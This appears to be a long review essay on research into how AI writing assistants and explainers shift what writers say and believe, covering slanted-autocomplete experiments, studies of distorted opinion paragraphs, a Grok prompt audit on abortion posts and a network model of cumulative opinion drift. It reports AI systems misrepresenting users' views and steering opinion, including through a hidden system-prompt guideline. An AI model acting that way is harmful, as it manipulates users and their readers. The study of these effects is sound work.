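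Across the 20 topics and two assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the final text, and 51% of the variation in its share of the text people typed themselves. Each additional suggestion a writer saw on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it in the post, about two of which the writer had typed. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times when only self-typed text counted.

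These numbers probably overstate the assistant's influence. A model continues what is already on the page, so a writer who starts on loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The writer has then influenced the suggestions, but the correlation looks the same as if the suggestions had influenced the writer. Both assistants also suggested popular topics, such as connections with friends and family, that people writing about social media would mention anyway.

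The comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the assistants changed what people wrote about. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant devoted more to friends and global connections. The groups with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics. It is less certain how much of that change reached the sentences people typed themselves, but the interviews suggest that some of it did. One participant said that misinformation and hate speech would never have come to mind without the suggestions.

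*AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect when people wrote about themselves, a subject on which they have plenty of their own to say. In the experiment, 200 people introduced themselves to strangers with help from an assistant trained to favour work, personal interests or hospitality. The results suggested that this training affected which topics people chose, although nobody had to say anything false or take a side. An assistant could change an opinion letter in the same way, by supplying the reasons while leaving the writer's position intact.

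### Writers who argued back

Three of the 19 people interviewed, however, found the assistant mainly intrusive. One found its views too different from their own, another found it unoriginal, and the trained writer objected that it suggested examples before there was an introduction. Others rejected particular suggestions that described things they had not experienced or were more negative than they wanted to be.

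Two participants opposed the assistant's suggestions in their writing. One, who disliked social media but had been given the assistant that favoured it, noticed early on how positive the suggestions were and decided to replace them with text that was "much more negative". The other saw a suggestion and argued the opposite side of the same topic, explaining that "it made me want to push back at it".

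These writers kept their side of the question, but the assistant still affected their posts by determining which points they answered. It may also have made them more extreme than they would have been alone. If so, an assistant built to redirect people amplified its opponents' views. Two interviews can't show how common this is. In the large experiment, the average post moved toward the assistant's position, so any backlash was too rare or too weak to cancel that shift. Some writers may still have moved the other way, but the data can't reliably identify them without a record of their earlier opinions.

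### A chat assistant and neutral essays

The user study by Abdulhai and colleagues is closer to everyday use than the autocomplete experiments because its chat assistant responded only when asked and had no hidden instruction to take a side. The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini in a chat window, which they could use however they liked.

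Twelve of the 55 participants didn't use the model at all, and another 16 used it mainly for information or advice. Abdulhai and colleagues combined these 28 into a group of light users, defined as people who said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat records supported this. The other 27 were heavy users. The researchers sorted people into these groups before analysing the results, which at least rules out choosing the cutoff that gave the most striking result.

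A language model then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the 27 heavy users than among the 45 people who wrote without AI. The two groups therefore produced roughly the same number of neutral essays. If each group produced ten, for example, the shares would be 37% and 22%. The difference was statistically significant, but with groups this small, a few essays would change it a lot.

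The larger difficulty is that people chose whether to be heavy users, and those with no firm opinion on money and happiness may be the ones who ask a chatbot to write the essay. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that the assistant has no effect on anyone's stance and that 12 of the 55 people with access to it are neutral to begin with, the same 22% as in the other group. If ten of them become heavy users and two become light users, 37% of heavy users' essays will be neutral, as before, even though the assistant changed no one's stance.

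The fair test compares all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't, because chance alone decided who was in each group. But this test would have little statistical power here. If the assistant raised the neutral share among heavy users from 22% to 37% and didn't affect light users, the share among all 55 would be about 29%, which a study of 100 people can't reliably distinguish from 22%. If the light users were neutral less often than the people without AI, that would suggest that undecided writers had sorted themselves into heavy use, while matching rates would make an effect of the assistant more likely.

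Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-generated essays fail to convey what their users think. The study can't establish this because it didn't measure users' own views on money and happiness before they used AI. The initial questionnaire asked about their writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not about this topic. Some heavy users may already have believed, reasonably, that the answer depends on circumstances.

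The chat records do show how an assistant could push people toward neutrality. One light user asked, "How does money lead to happiness?" The reply began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted", gave seven reasons why money helps, and ended by noting that other factors matter too. This writer used the reasons and still argued that money makes life better, but someone who pasted the reply into an essay would have ended up with an overview of the question.

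Another light user wrote in a draft that "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness", and asked for help making it clearer. After two rounds of advice, the writer called money "not strictly necessary" in the finished essay. The writer may have made that change alone, but the model had offered similar wording, including an opening in which the answer "may depend on various factors". Light users' essays resembled those written without AI on the embedding map, but such a map would probably not show a loss of confidence.

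Heavy users also gave different kinds of reasons. People writing alone tended to argue from personal experience, while the AI-generated essays relied more on statistics and logic and used about half as many pronouns. The heavy users' own habits could again explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the generated essays clustered in a part of the embedding map where no unassisted essay appeared.

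### Voice and control

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays and reported struggling about as much to write them. Satisfaction is evidently a poor sign that a text sounds like its author, let alone that it says what its author thinks.

By contrast, the writers with inline suggestions whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly felt that the text was theirs, because they had approved every sentence and could revise any of it. The two kinds of help may feel different because a person who asks a chatbot for an essay can see that the chatbot wrote it, while someone who accepts half a sentence and finishes it loses track of who contributed what. If so, inline suggestions could pose a greater risk to the writer's stance even when they supply less of the text,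 because the writer has less reason to check them.

Matching the assistant's style to the writer might strengthen that feeling. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024), people wrote requests for promotion with suggestions in either a hesitant or a self-assured style. The style made no difference to whether people felt included by the assistant, but those who felt included also felt more in control and more like the author. People who accepted more suggestions felt less in control, though this effect was weaker when they felt included. A sense of ownership therefore depends partly on how comfortable people are with the assistant. An assistant that imitated the resident's chatty tone could make the letter feel more personal while steering it away from the resident's view, and the resident would be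 less likely to notice the change.

Bhat and colleagues recommend separating help with wording from help with ideas. Inline suggestions would appear only when the writer's direction is already clear. Anything that might change the topic or the stance would go in a sidebar, where the writer can consider it deliberately, preferably alongside alternatives. The advice is a sensible response to the interviews, but the researchers haven't tested whether such a design reduces the shift. The software would also have to recognise within about a second when a suggestion would change the stance, which raises the measurement problem again.

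### Slanted assistants and ordinary ones

Researchers deliberately biased the assistants used in the autocomplete experiments on social media and on issues such as the death penalty. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to test whether this kind of influence is possible. They found that it is, but their figures don't measure how large the effect would be with an ordinary assistant.

By a rough calculation, the effect of an ordinary assistant with a slight lean would be hard to detect. Of the complete sentences suggested by Jakesch and colleagues' assistant, 86% supported the side it was set up to favor and 8% were balanced, so at most 6% opposed it, a lean of about 80 percentage points. An ordinary assistant whose suggestions on some issue split 55 to 45 would have a lean of only 10 points. If influence is proportional to the lean, which is only a guess, the shift in attitudes would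 fall from about 0.2 standard deviations to 0.025. An experiment would then need about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had about 500.

Other differences could make the effect larger in everyday use. Participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, whereas people use real ones for years. Repeated nudges might add up, or each might fade before the next arrives. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably temporary, but they didn't check later.

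An ordinary model can also pull writing in one direction without being told to. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write on culturally familiar subjects with and without suggestions from a model with a Western outlook. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans. The finding concerns style and cultural detail, so it doesn't show that ordinary suggestions change anyone's position on a public question.

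Ordinary assistants may also go wrong in ways that experiments with a slanted one can't reveal. The model in the social media experiment followed writers who argued strongly, until the researchers stopped it. An assistant that always follows the writer is unlikely to redirect anyone who has taken a clear position, but it could keep supplying arguments for that position and leave the writer more extreme. Writers who haven't taken a position would get a typical next sentence, which might favour a charge on drivers in one letter and oppose a ban on parking in the next. An experiment that averaged the results for both topics could find no shift.

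## How writers and readers judge AI-assisted opinion writing

An AI assistant can change how a writer comes across even without a hidden slant. Röttger and colleagues gave standard commercial models an ordinary writing task, and readers found the writers more extreme and more confident than they had seemed in their own words. Most of the writers still preferred the AI version, though they said they didn't want to seem more extreme. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and a later revision slightly changed some of the figures.

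### Two paragraphs by the same writer

The main experiment ran in June and July 2025. The 1,501 writers roughly matched the UK census on age, gender and race. They all lived in the UK, so the results may not carry over to other languages and political cultures. Each writer got three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100 with equal numbers leaning left and right. One proposition in the pool was "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens."

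For each proposition, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT wrote a paragraph from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph, and then chose either that or their own paragraph to explain their opinion to someone.

A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs blind, ten each, on 29 attributes of the text and its writer. They scored twenty attributes from 0 to 100 and chose categories for the rest, such as income, education and gender. The main comparison uses the AI paragraphs with any edits the writers made. It leaves out the 15.7% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own paragraph, because those AI versions would probably never have reached a reader.

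The researchers report each shift on the 0-to-100 scales as an average marginal effect. They first fitted a regression suited to a scale with fixed ends:

logit(expected rating / 100) = a + b · AI + reader effect

Here AI is 1 for an AI-assisted paragraph and 0 for the writer's own, logit(p) means log(p / (1 − p)), and the reader effect allows for people who rate everything high or low. The coefficient b is on the logit scale, so the same b moves ratings by more points in the middle of the rating scale than near the ends. If b is 0.3, a reader who would give unassisted paragraphs 50 gives AI-assisted ones 57.4, while one who would give unassisted paragraphs 90 gives AI-assisted ones 92.4. The average marginal effect is the average of these differences across the data. For these two readers alone, it would be (7.4 + 2.4) / 2, or 4.9 points.

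The 7.8-point rise in perceived confidence and the 4.5-point rise in perceived extremity are average marginal effects. Extremity is measured regardless of which side a writer is on, so it seems more likely that the AI strengthened writers' stances than changed them, though turning a mild supporter into a fierce opponent would also raise extremity. The largest shift, 22.7 points in the paper's original version, was in how informative the paragraph seemed. In that version, writers also seemed more optimistic (+9.5) and a little less angry (−3.2), and the odds of readers placing them at a higher education level were 5.3 times as high.

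Very small shifts, such as the 0.8-point fall in apparent openness to changing one's mind, are less reliable than their p-values suggest. The regression accounts for differences between readers but not between writers or propositions, because the fuller models didn't converge reliably. So it treats the ten or so ratings of one paragraph as more independent than they are.

The pattern held across models from different companies. All three models shifted ratings in the same direction on 18 of the 20 scales, and no two produced clear shifts in opposite directions. But the models are now well over a year old, so the shifts may be larger or smaller with current assistants.

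Average distortion fell as writers supplied more text, from 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. But extremity rose most when the model worked from bullet points, even though they contain more information than a rating. This may be because a list of reasons for a view seldom includes the reasons for doubting it, so a model that turns the list into prose produces a one-sided case. From a rating of 60, the model can at least infer that the writer is lukewarm.

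### What writers chose and what they said they wanted

Writers edited the AI paragraph in 23% of cases, mostly lightly. They preferred it to their own in 63.0% of cases, preferred their own in 15.7% and had no preference in the rest. The low editing rate is weaker evidence of approval than these preferences, because leaving the AI paragraph unedited saved writers work, while choosing it over a paragraph they had already written did not.

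In 52.1% of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. Those 1,477 cases are about a third of the 4,503 total.

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how much they agreed with statements such as "I am okay with AI writing assistance making my writing seem more relevant". A score of 50 meant ambivalence. The table lists the writers' average answers next to the shifts that readers saw. The first three shifts come from the original version of the paper.

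| Change | Shift in readers' ratings | Writers' average tolerance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.0 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +22.7 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.3 | 71.7 |
| More extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The researchers later used weights to select less distorted paragraphs, and these weights imply that about 69% of writers objected to seeming more extreme and about 45% to seeming more moderate. Many people would therefore dislike neutralisation too, though fewer than dislike exaggeration.

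The writers weren't necessarily inconsistent. The tolerance question covered one change at a time, but they chose between two whole paragraphs, and someone can dislike seeming more extreme but accept it to get a clearer text. Others probably didn't notice the shift. The 4.5 points are an average over thousands of paragraphs, and a writer looking at one paragraph can't see how readers would score it.

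### Distortion or better expression

A researcher can't tell from the gap between readers' ratings of the two versions whether the AI distorted the writer's view or expressed it better than the writer could. The researcher also needs the writer's own answer to the question the readers answered. Suppose the resident rates their own confidence at 60. If readers put the resident's letter at 45 and the AI version at 63, the AI has cut the error from 15 points to 3. If they put the two letters at 58 and 66, the AI has increased the error from 2 points to 6.

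The revised paper makes this comparison for confidence and other attributes, and finds that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate. This is the best evidence that the AI distorts views, because it doesn't assume that the writer's own paragraph stated them faithfully. Readers' ratings also became more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation was 24.1 for people's own paragraphs and 20.5 for AI-assisted ones. The loss of accuracy suggests that ratings didn't narrow mainly because the AI removed the random effects of clumsy writing, since that should have helped readers judge the writers more accurately.

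I would be wrong to treat the matter as closed on this evidence alone, since writers and readers may use the same scale differently.

If people tend to rate themselves as less confident than others would rate them, any text that sounds assured will look inaccurate. The assistant could also have helped a minority even if average accuracy fell, perhaps the people whose own paragraphs had seemed the most hesitant.

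Follow-up questions would avoid the problem of scales. Before showing writers any AI text, the researcher could ask each of them a specific question, such as whether they would still support the charge if the money didn't go to the buses. Some readers would then predict the answer from the writer's own letter and others from the AI version. If the AI version expresses the writer's view better, its readers should predict more of the answers correctly.

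A writer's approval of an AI-assisted draft is some evidence that it preserves their stance, but people readily endorse statements they never made. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly alter a person's answer and then ask the person to explain it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick paper survey to reverse people's recorded moral opinions, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on political issues during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

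Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected one as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant praised the "specific and accurate information" in a rejected response that contained factual errors.

These participants believed the altered answer was theirs. The writers in the UK experiment knew an AI had produced the paragraph, so they should have been more alert to a mismatch. People may also sense a mismatch that they don't report. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Asking writers how sure they are of each claim in a finished letter might therefore reveal more than asking whether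 the letter reflects their view.

### Warnings and human review

Writers might choose distorted paragraphs because they don't know about the distortion, or because they know and think the clarity is worth it. Röttger and colleagues tested this by repeating the task with 669 new writers, most of whom saw a pop-up before they edited and again before they chose. One version warned of unwelcome changes, for example that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Another mentioned welcome changes, such as greater clarity, and a third mentioned both.

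Without a pop-up, people edited the AI paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-ups reliably changed either rate. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. Warnings had also failed in the autocomplete experiments.

The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. Only 154 writers saw the pop-up about unwelcome changes and about 170 saw none, with three paragraphs each. By a rough calculation, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points in the editing rate, so the experiment would probably have missed a rise from 23% to 28%.

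The pop-up also described AI in general, so a writer could believe the warning and still see nothing extreme in the paragraph on the screen. A stronger test would show writers how extreme readers are likely to find the AI paragraph and the writer's own. Anyone who still chose the more extreme version would have knowingly accepted the trade-off.

These results bear on human review, the usual safeguard against a bad AI draft. The writers left more than three-quarters of the AI paragraphs unedited, even though they had just stated their opinion in their own words and were explicitly told to edit the text until it reflected that opinion.

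Requiring more effort to approve AI suggestions can help writers reject flawed ones. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented studies and another that misinterpreted the possible results. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. Among the 129 students compared, those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write a reason accepted 41%. Having to write a reason did not lower their acceptance of sound suggestions.

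Many of the reasons were weak, such as "extra evidence always nice" for the invented studies, even though a careful student could identify these flaws. A sentence that slightly overstates the writer's view contains no such error, and a student could easily justify accepting it by saying it "sounds better".

The stakes in the UK experiment were low, since nobody was sending a paragraph to an employer or a newspaper. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might check more carefully when misrepresentation could have consequences for them. Money alone doesn't seem to guarantee careful checking. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) told people with a computer science background that they could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted a research abstract they had edited. When the editors didn't know who had written the abstract, they changed about 63 fewer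 characters in AI-written ones than in human-written ones. Editors with doctorates instead changed the AI-written abstracts more, so expertise may protect writers better than incentives do. However, the abstracts described other people's research, so the editors had no opinion of their own to defend.

### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments tested whether distortion affects what readers do and believe. Röttger and colleagues used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main experiment. Each pair had a writer's own paragraph and an AI-assisted one, for which the AI had worked from bullet points. They excluded pairs where the writer had clearly preferred the unaided paragraph. From the rest, they chose the 200 pairs with the largest average difference in readers' ratings across the twenty scales and the 200 with the smallest.

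In the first experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. In each of four rounds, they read a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of the money to send to the paragraph's author. The researchers told them that the author would get three times what they sent and could choose how much to give back, so readers who sent money were relying on the author to be fair. The researchers actually fixed the return at one and a half times the amount sent.

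The second experiment measured persuasion. Its 7,996 readers rated their agreement with five propositions before and after reading one paragraph per proposition. Four paragraphs argued about the proposition, and the fifth was a control text on something unrelated, such as coral reefs. The score was how far a reader moved toward the paragraph's position.

Readers trusted AI-assisted writers substantially more, and found their writing more persuasive, when the AI had distorted more. This doesn't show that distortion caused the extra trust, because the researchers selected pairs with large gaps between the writer's own paragraph and the AI's, rather than creating the gaps. A gap can be large because the AI paragraph is unusually impressive or because the writer's own is unusually weak. AI paragraphs vary less than human ones, so weak human paragraphs probably account for many of the large gaps.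 A cleaner experiment would show different readers AI versions of the same writer's paragraph, each exaggerated to a different degree.

The measure of distortion also covers much more than stance. Informativeness shifted about five times as much as extremity, and readers may simply trust people who seem well informed. The persuasion score measures movement toward the position in the text, which may not be the writer's. If an AI version overstated the resident's support for the charge and persuaded a neighbour of that stronger view, the result would count as successful persuasion.

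Polishing a finished text may have little effect on trust. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 people rated posts in their original form or after one of two models had refined them. The average difference in trustworthiness was 0.016 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.09 to +0.13). This result is compatible with the trust game, because the models started from complete posts, where distortion tends to be smaller. However, the study used only six original posts.

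The instructions given to the model affected readers' trust more than whether AI was used. Readers rated posts 0.23 points more trustworthy when the model was prompted to adapt them for LinkedIn and add an idea of its own than when it was prompted only to refine them. Readers had no way of knowing that the idea wasn't the author's. A reason invented by the model could likewise make the writer of an opinion letter seem more trustworthy.

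None of these readers knew which texts involved AI, and knowing could reverse the advantage. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some readers found a writer less credible once they learned of the AI's role. One said, "It seemed like AI explained most of the reasoning," and then found the writer hard to trust. Readers are unlikely to detect AI's role without being told. Even when Joos and colleagues asked directly, participants identified only 43% of the AI-altered posts and tended to assume a human had written what they were reading.

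## Deployed systems and effects across many writers

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button called "enhance your post" that rewrote users' posts. LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion registered users, according to Fortune (2026), so even a slight bias in the tool could have affected a great many texts. In *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported at the end of July that the company was replacing "enhance your post" with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice. LinkedIn announced this alongside measures against low-quality AI posts, so concern about stance probably wasn't the reason.

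Nobody outside LinkedIn seems to have measured whether the button changed people's stances. Tsirtsis and colleagues had it in mind when they tested how models improve posts, but they chose their own prompts and models. Their results therefore show how a similar button can change a post about feminism, but don't measure the effect of LinkedIn's. A proofreader is a sensible replacement, since requests for grammar corrections produced the smallest changes in the student essays. That finding is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't test the proofreader itself.

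### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

X, formerly Twitter, has an "Explain this post" button that uses the AI model Grok to give background on someone else's post. Grok's developer, xAI, has published the prompt behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature.

They collected 78 posts about abortion that were still online, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. They put the address of each post into the published prompt and sent it to Grok 4.1 Fast, with web search and X search switched on. They ran each post five times, and Grok returned three one-sentence claims per run, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

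Grok's claims supported the post's stance 35% of the time and opposed it 10% of the time when the post was pro-choice, compared with more than half and 4% when it was pro-life. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38), and 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

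This comparison alone doesn't prove bias, because the two sets of posts may differ in more than stance. If the pro-life posts mentioned more events or studies that Grok could look up, a fair explainer might support them more often. Changing the prompt while keeping the posts the same gives better evidence.

The prompt contains four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers repeated the audit four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. One guideline is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for boldly indifferent to what others think.) Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28) and the gap in opposition by 5 points (2 to 8). No other guideline significantly widened both gaps, and without this one neither gap was statistically significant.

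The rest of the prompt may still be biased. Subtracting 20 from 24 leaves a gap of about 4 points, and 39 posts on each side are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The researchers also don't report checking GPT-5.4's labels against human ones. One of the five anti-abortion examples in the model's instructions appears twice, though this probably made little difference. A constant labeling error would mostly cancel out when comparing prompts, so the finding about the guideline is more reliable than the size of the original gap. That finding still covers only one topic and posts about ten years old.

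Explaining a post also differs from rewriting it. If a neighbour asks Grok to explain the resident's post about the rush-hour charge, the resident's words don't change, and the neighbour can see that the added claims are Grok's. An explanation also shouldn't always agree with the post, since useful context for a false claim will contradict it. An audit of explanations therefore can't use the original post as a baseline, and has to look for unequal treatment of the two sides.

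One of the audit's findings applies to writing assistants. The guideline tilted the output toward one side on abortion, even though it doesn't mention abortion and asks for objectivity in the same sentence. Someone reading it before launch could easily have missed the problem. A company that adds "be bold and original" to a writing assistant's prompt might shift the stance of its users' letters without intending to, and only a test on both sides of several topics would reveal it.

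### Peer reviews at an AI conference

A peer review should express the reviewer's own judgment of the paper. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Software from the AI-detection company Pangram had classified 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews as AI-generated or heavily edited by AI.

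The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as entirely human and one classified as entirely AI-written. Both reviews concern the same paper, so differences in the papers' quality can't explain the results. Scores averaged 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The study's abstract describes the AI scores as a full point higher, but these averages differ by 0.30.

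Human and AI-written reviews differed more in their reasons than in their scores. GPT-4o sorted the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories. Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, 32% more likely to praise its clarity and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility and 84% more likely to discuss scalability (whether a method would still work on larger problems). These percentages are relative, so they can make the differences sound larger than they are. For example, about 17% of human reviews listed clarity as a strength, against 12% or 13% of AI-written ones.

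Reviewers decided for themselves whether to use AI, so none of this shows that it changed any particular reviewer's judgment. Suppose AI changes no scores, and that lenient reviewers give an average of 4.6 and strict ones 4.0. If 70% of the reviewers who use AI are lenient but only 20% of the others are, AI users will average 4.42 and the others 4.12, almost exactly the gap the researchers found.

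The same problem affects the criteria. Reviewers who are short of time or new to the subject may find it easier to ask about reproducibility than to judge the research's importance, and they may also be more likely to use AI. The detector could add to the problem if it misclassifies formulaic human prose as AI text, because reviewers who work through a checklist may raise different points from those who don't. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that detection errors could introduce correlations.

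A fairer test would have reviewers record a score and their main reasons as soon as they finish reading, and then let a randomly chosen half write the review with AI. If the AI group's final reviews departed further from those notes than the other group's did, the assistant would be the likely cause. The test should also include reviewers who write their own review and have AI polish it. The published comparison did not include them, although only they have a finished text to preserve.

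If AI did cause the difference in scores, the immediate effect would be small. Raising one of a paper's four reviews by 0.30 lifts its average by less than 0.1, which would matter only in borderline cases. The change in criteria could matter more over time, because researchers consider past reviews when they write their next paper.

### How small edits can add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when the same AI edits posts throughout a social network, where people read posts and then write their own. Their model extends Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's standard 1990 model of social influence.

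Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and updates it in rounds by mixing their initial opinion with what they read:

new opinion = s · (initial opinion) + (1 − s) · (average position of neighbours' posts)

The neighbours are the people whose posts someone reads, and the average gives more weight to the more influential ones. The number s is the person's stubbornness, the weight they keep on their initial opinion. Without AI, a post expresses its author's current opinion, x. With AI, it expresses

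f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

where v is the position toward which the AI pulls every text and m is the weight that the author's own opinion keeps. If m is 1, the AI changes nothing.

Suppose everyone in the resident's town starts at 0.5 on the rush-hour charge and has a stubbornness of 0.2. The AI has m = 0.9 and v = 0.8, so one edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. Without AI, opinions would stay at 0.5, because everyone would read posts that matched their view. With AI, everyone reads posts at 0.53, and after one round their opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They then write new posts from this opinion, and the AI edits those too.

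| Round | Opinion before | Post that others read | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.552 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.567 | 0.554 |
| Equilibrium | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.586 |

At equilibrium, another round leaves the opinion where it was:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08) = 0.164 + 0.72x

This gives x = 0.164 / 0.28, or about 0.586. The town has moved by 0.086, nearly three times the effect of one edit, although the AI's pull was never stronger than at the start.

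The shift grows because each round adds 0.024 and keeps 72% of the existing shift. The total is 0.024 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …), which is 0.024 / 0.28, or 0.086 again. Multiplied out, the weights in each round are 20% on a person's initial opinion, 72% on their neighbours' actual opinions and 8% on the AI's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes.

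They also prove a general result for networks where everyone is equally stubborn and each person's total influence on others equals the influence they receive. In such a network, the final shift in the average opinion is the average effect of one edit multiplied by

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

In the town, this factor is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. The network amplifies the AI's bias only when the factor exceeds 1, which requires m(1 − s) to be greater than s. With this AI, that means a stubbornness below about 0.47. If the townspeople had a stubbornness of 0.5, the factor would be 0.91 and the final shift 0.027, slightly less than the effect of a single edit. If they had no stubbornness at all, everyone would end up at 0.8.

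### Simulations on real networks

To test whether the effect holds under less idealized conditions, the researchers simulated it on samples of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter sample has 81,306 users and about 1.8 million connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to the edits that Gemma 3 12B had made on each topic. A chosen share of users had the AI edit every post, while the others wrote unaided. They ran each simulation for 100 rounds and repeated it 20 times.

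In the main simulation about abortion, 40% of users initially leaned in favour and the average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion. It became more favourable as more people used the AI, which tends to make posts on this topic more favourable. Topics where the AI's edits shifted posts more generally also had larger long-run changes in opinion.

The opinions of people who never use the AI also shift, because they read posts by people who do. In the town example, if 60% of each person's neighbours use the AI, the equilibrium is 0.558, so 60% of the edits produce about two-thirds of the full shift.

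In the simulations, with 60% of users adopting the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit. This is the highest ratio across many combinations of stubbornness and initial opinion, not a typical one. It also doesn't necessarily mean a large change in opinion, because the ratio can be high when the average effect of one edit is small.

On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some individuals' opinions kept changing, although the average settled. The researchers also tried a version in which people with strong opinions use AI less, and people become less stubborn when their neighbours disagree with their initial view. They report that the average moved further toward the AI's side when strong opinions reduced AI use more, even though this meant less editing. They don't explain why, but perhaps the edits had been pulling the most favourable posts back toward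 the middle.

Several of the model's assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. Its readers take an edited post as its author's real opinion and always move toward it, whereas real readers may scroll past a post, distrust it or react against it. Its AI users accept every edit in every round, even edits that misrepresent their views. The simulation includes no outside events, such as news or campaigns, that could interrupt the drift. Experiments and real-world data have supported the original model of social influence, but not this version, in which AI edits posts.

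The stubbornness values are assumptions too. Many people have held their views on abortion for years, so 0.3 seems low for them. The rounds don't correspond to any set length of time, so 100 rounds could represent a few months of arguing online or several decades.

The main weakness of classifier scores also affects the fitted curves. If an edit only makes a supporter's post clearer, the simulation counts the post as a stronger opinion and shifts its readers' opinions accordingly.

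But the model also omits an effect that would make the shift larger. In the model, an edited post influences its readers but not its author. In the experiments with slanted autocomplete, writers' own attitudes moved toward the assistant's position.

The simulations show that a small average shift in each post may do harm when the same system edits posts for many people who read one another. A consistent lean would not average out across a network the way random errors in individual posts largely would. The simulations don't predict how far opinion will move on any platform, and Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the real effect would take a large study on an actual platform.

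### What developers' rules and tests cover

Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should avoid steering users and be objective by default. The rules also prohibit using the models in any deployment to manipulate people at scale or undermine human autonomy. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using system messages, its own hidden instructions, to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Its summary of the August 2026 revision lists no change to the rules on steering or on editing people's text.

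Some of these commitments apply only to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes to a model's behaviour in ChatGPT, including changes made through system messages, but only encourages other developers to do the same. A writing app built on an OpenAI model could therefore have a prompt like Grok's and keep it private, as long as the app followed OpenAI's usage policies.

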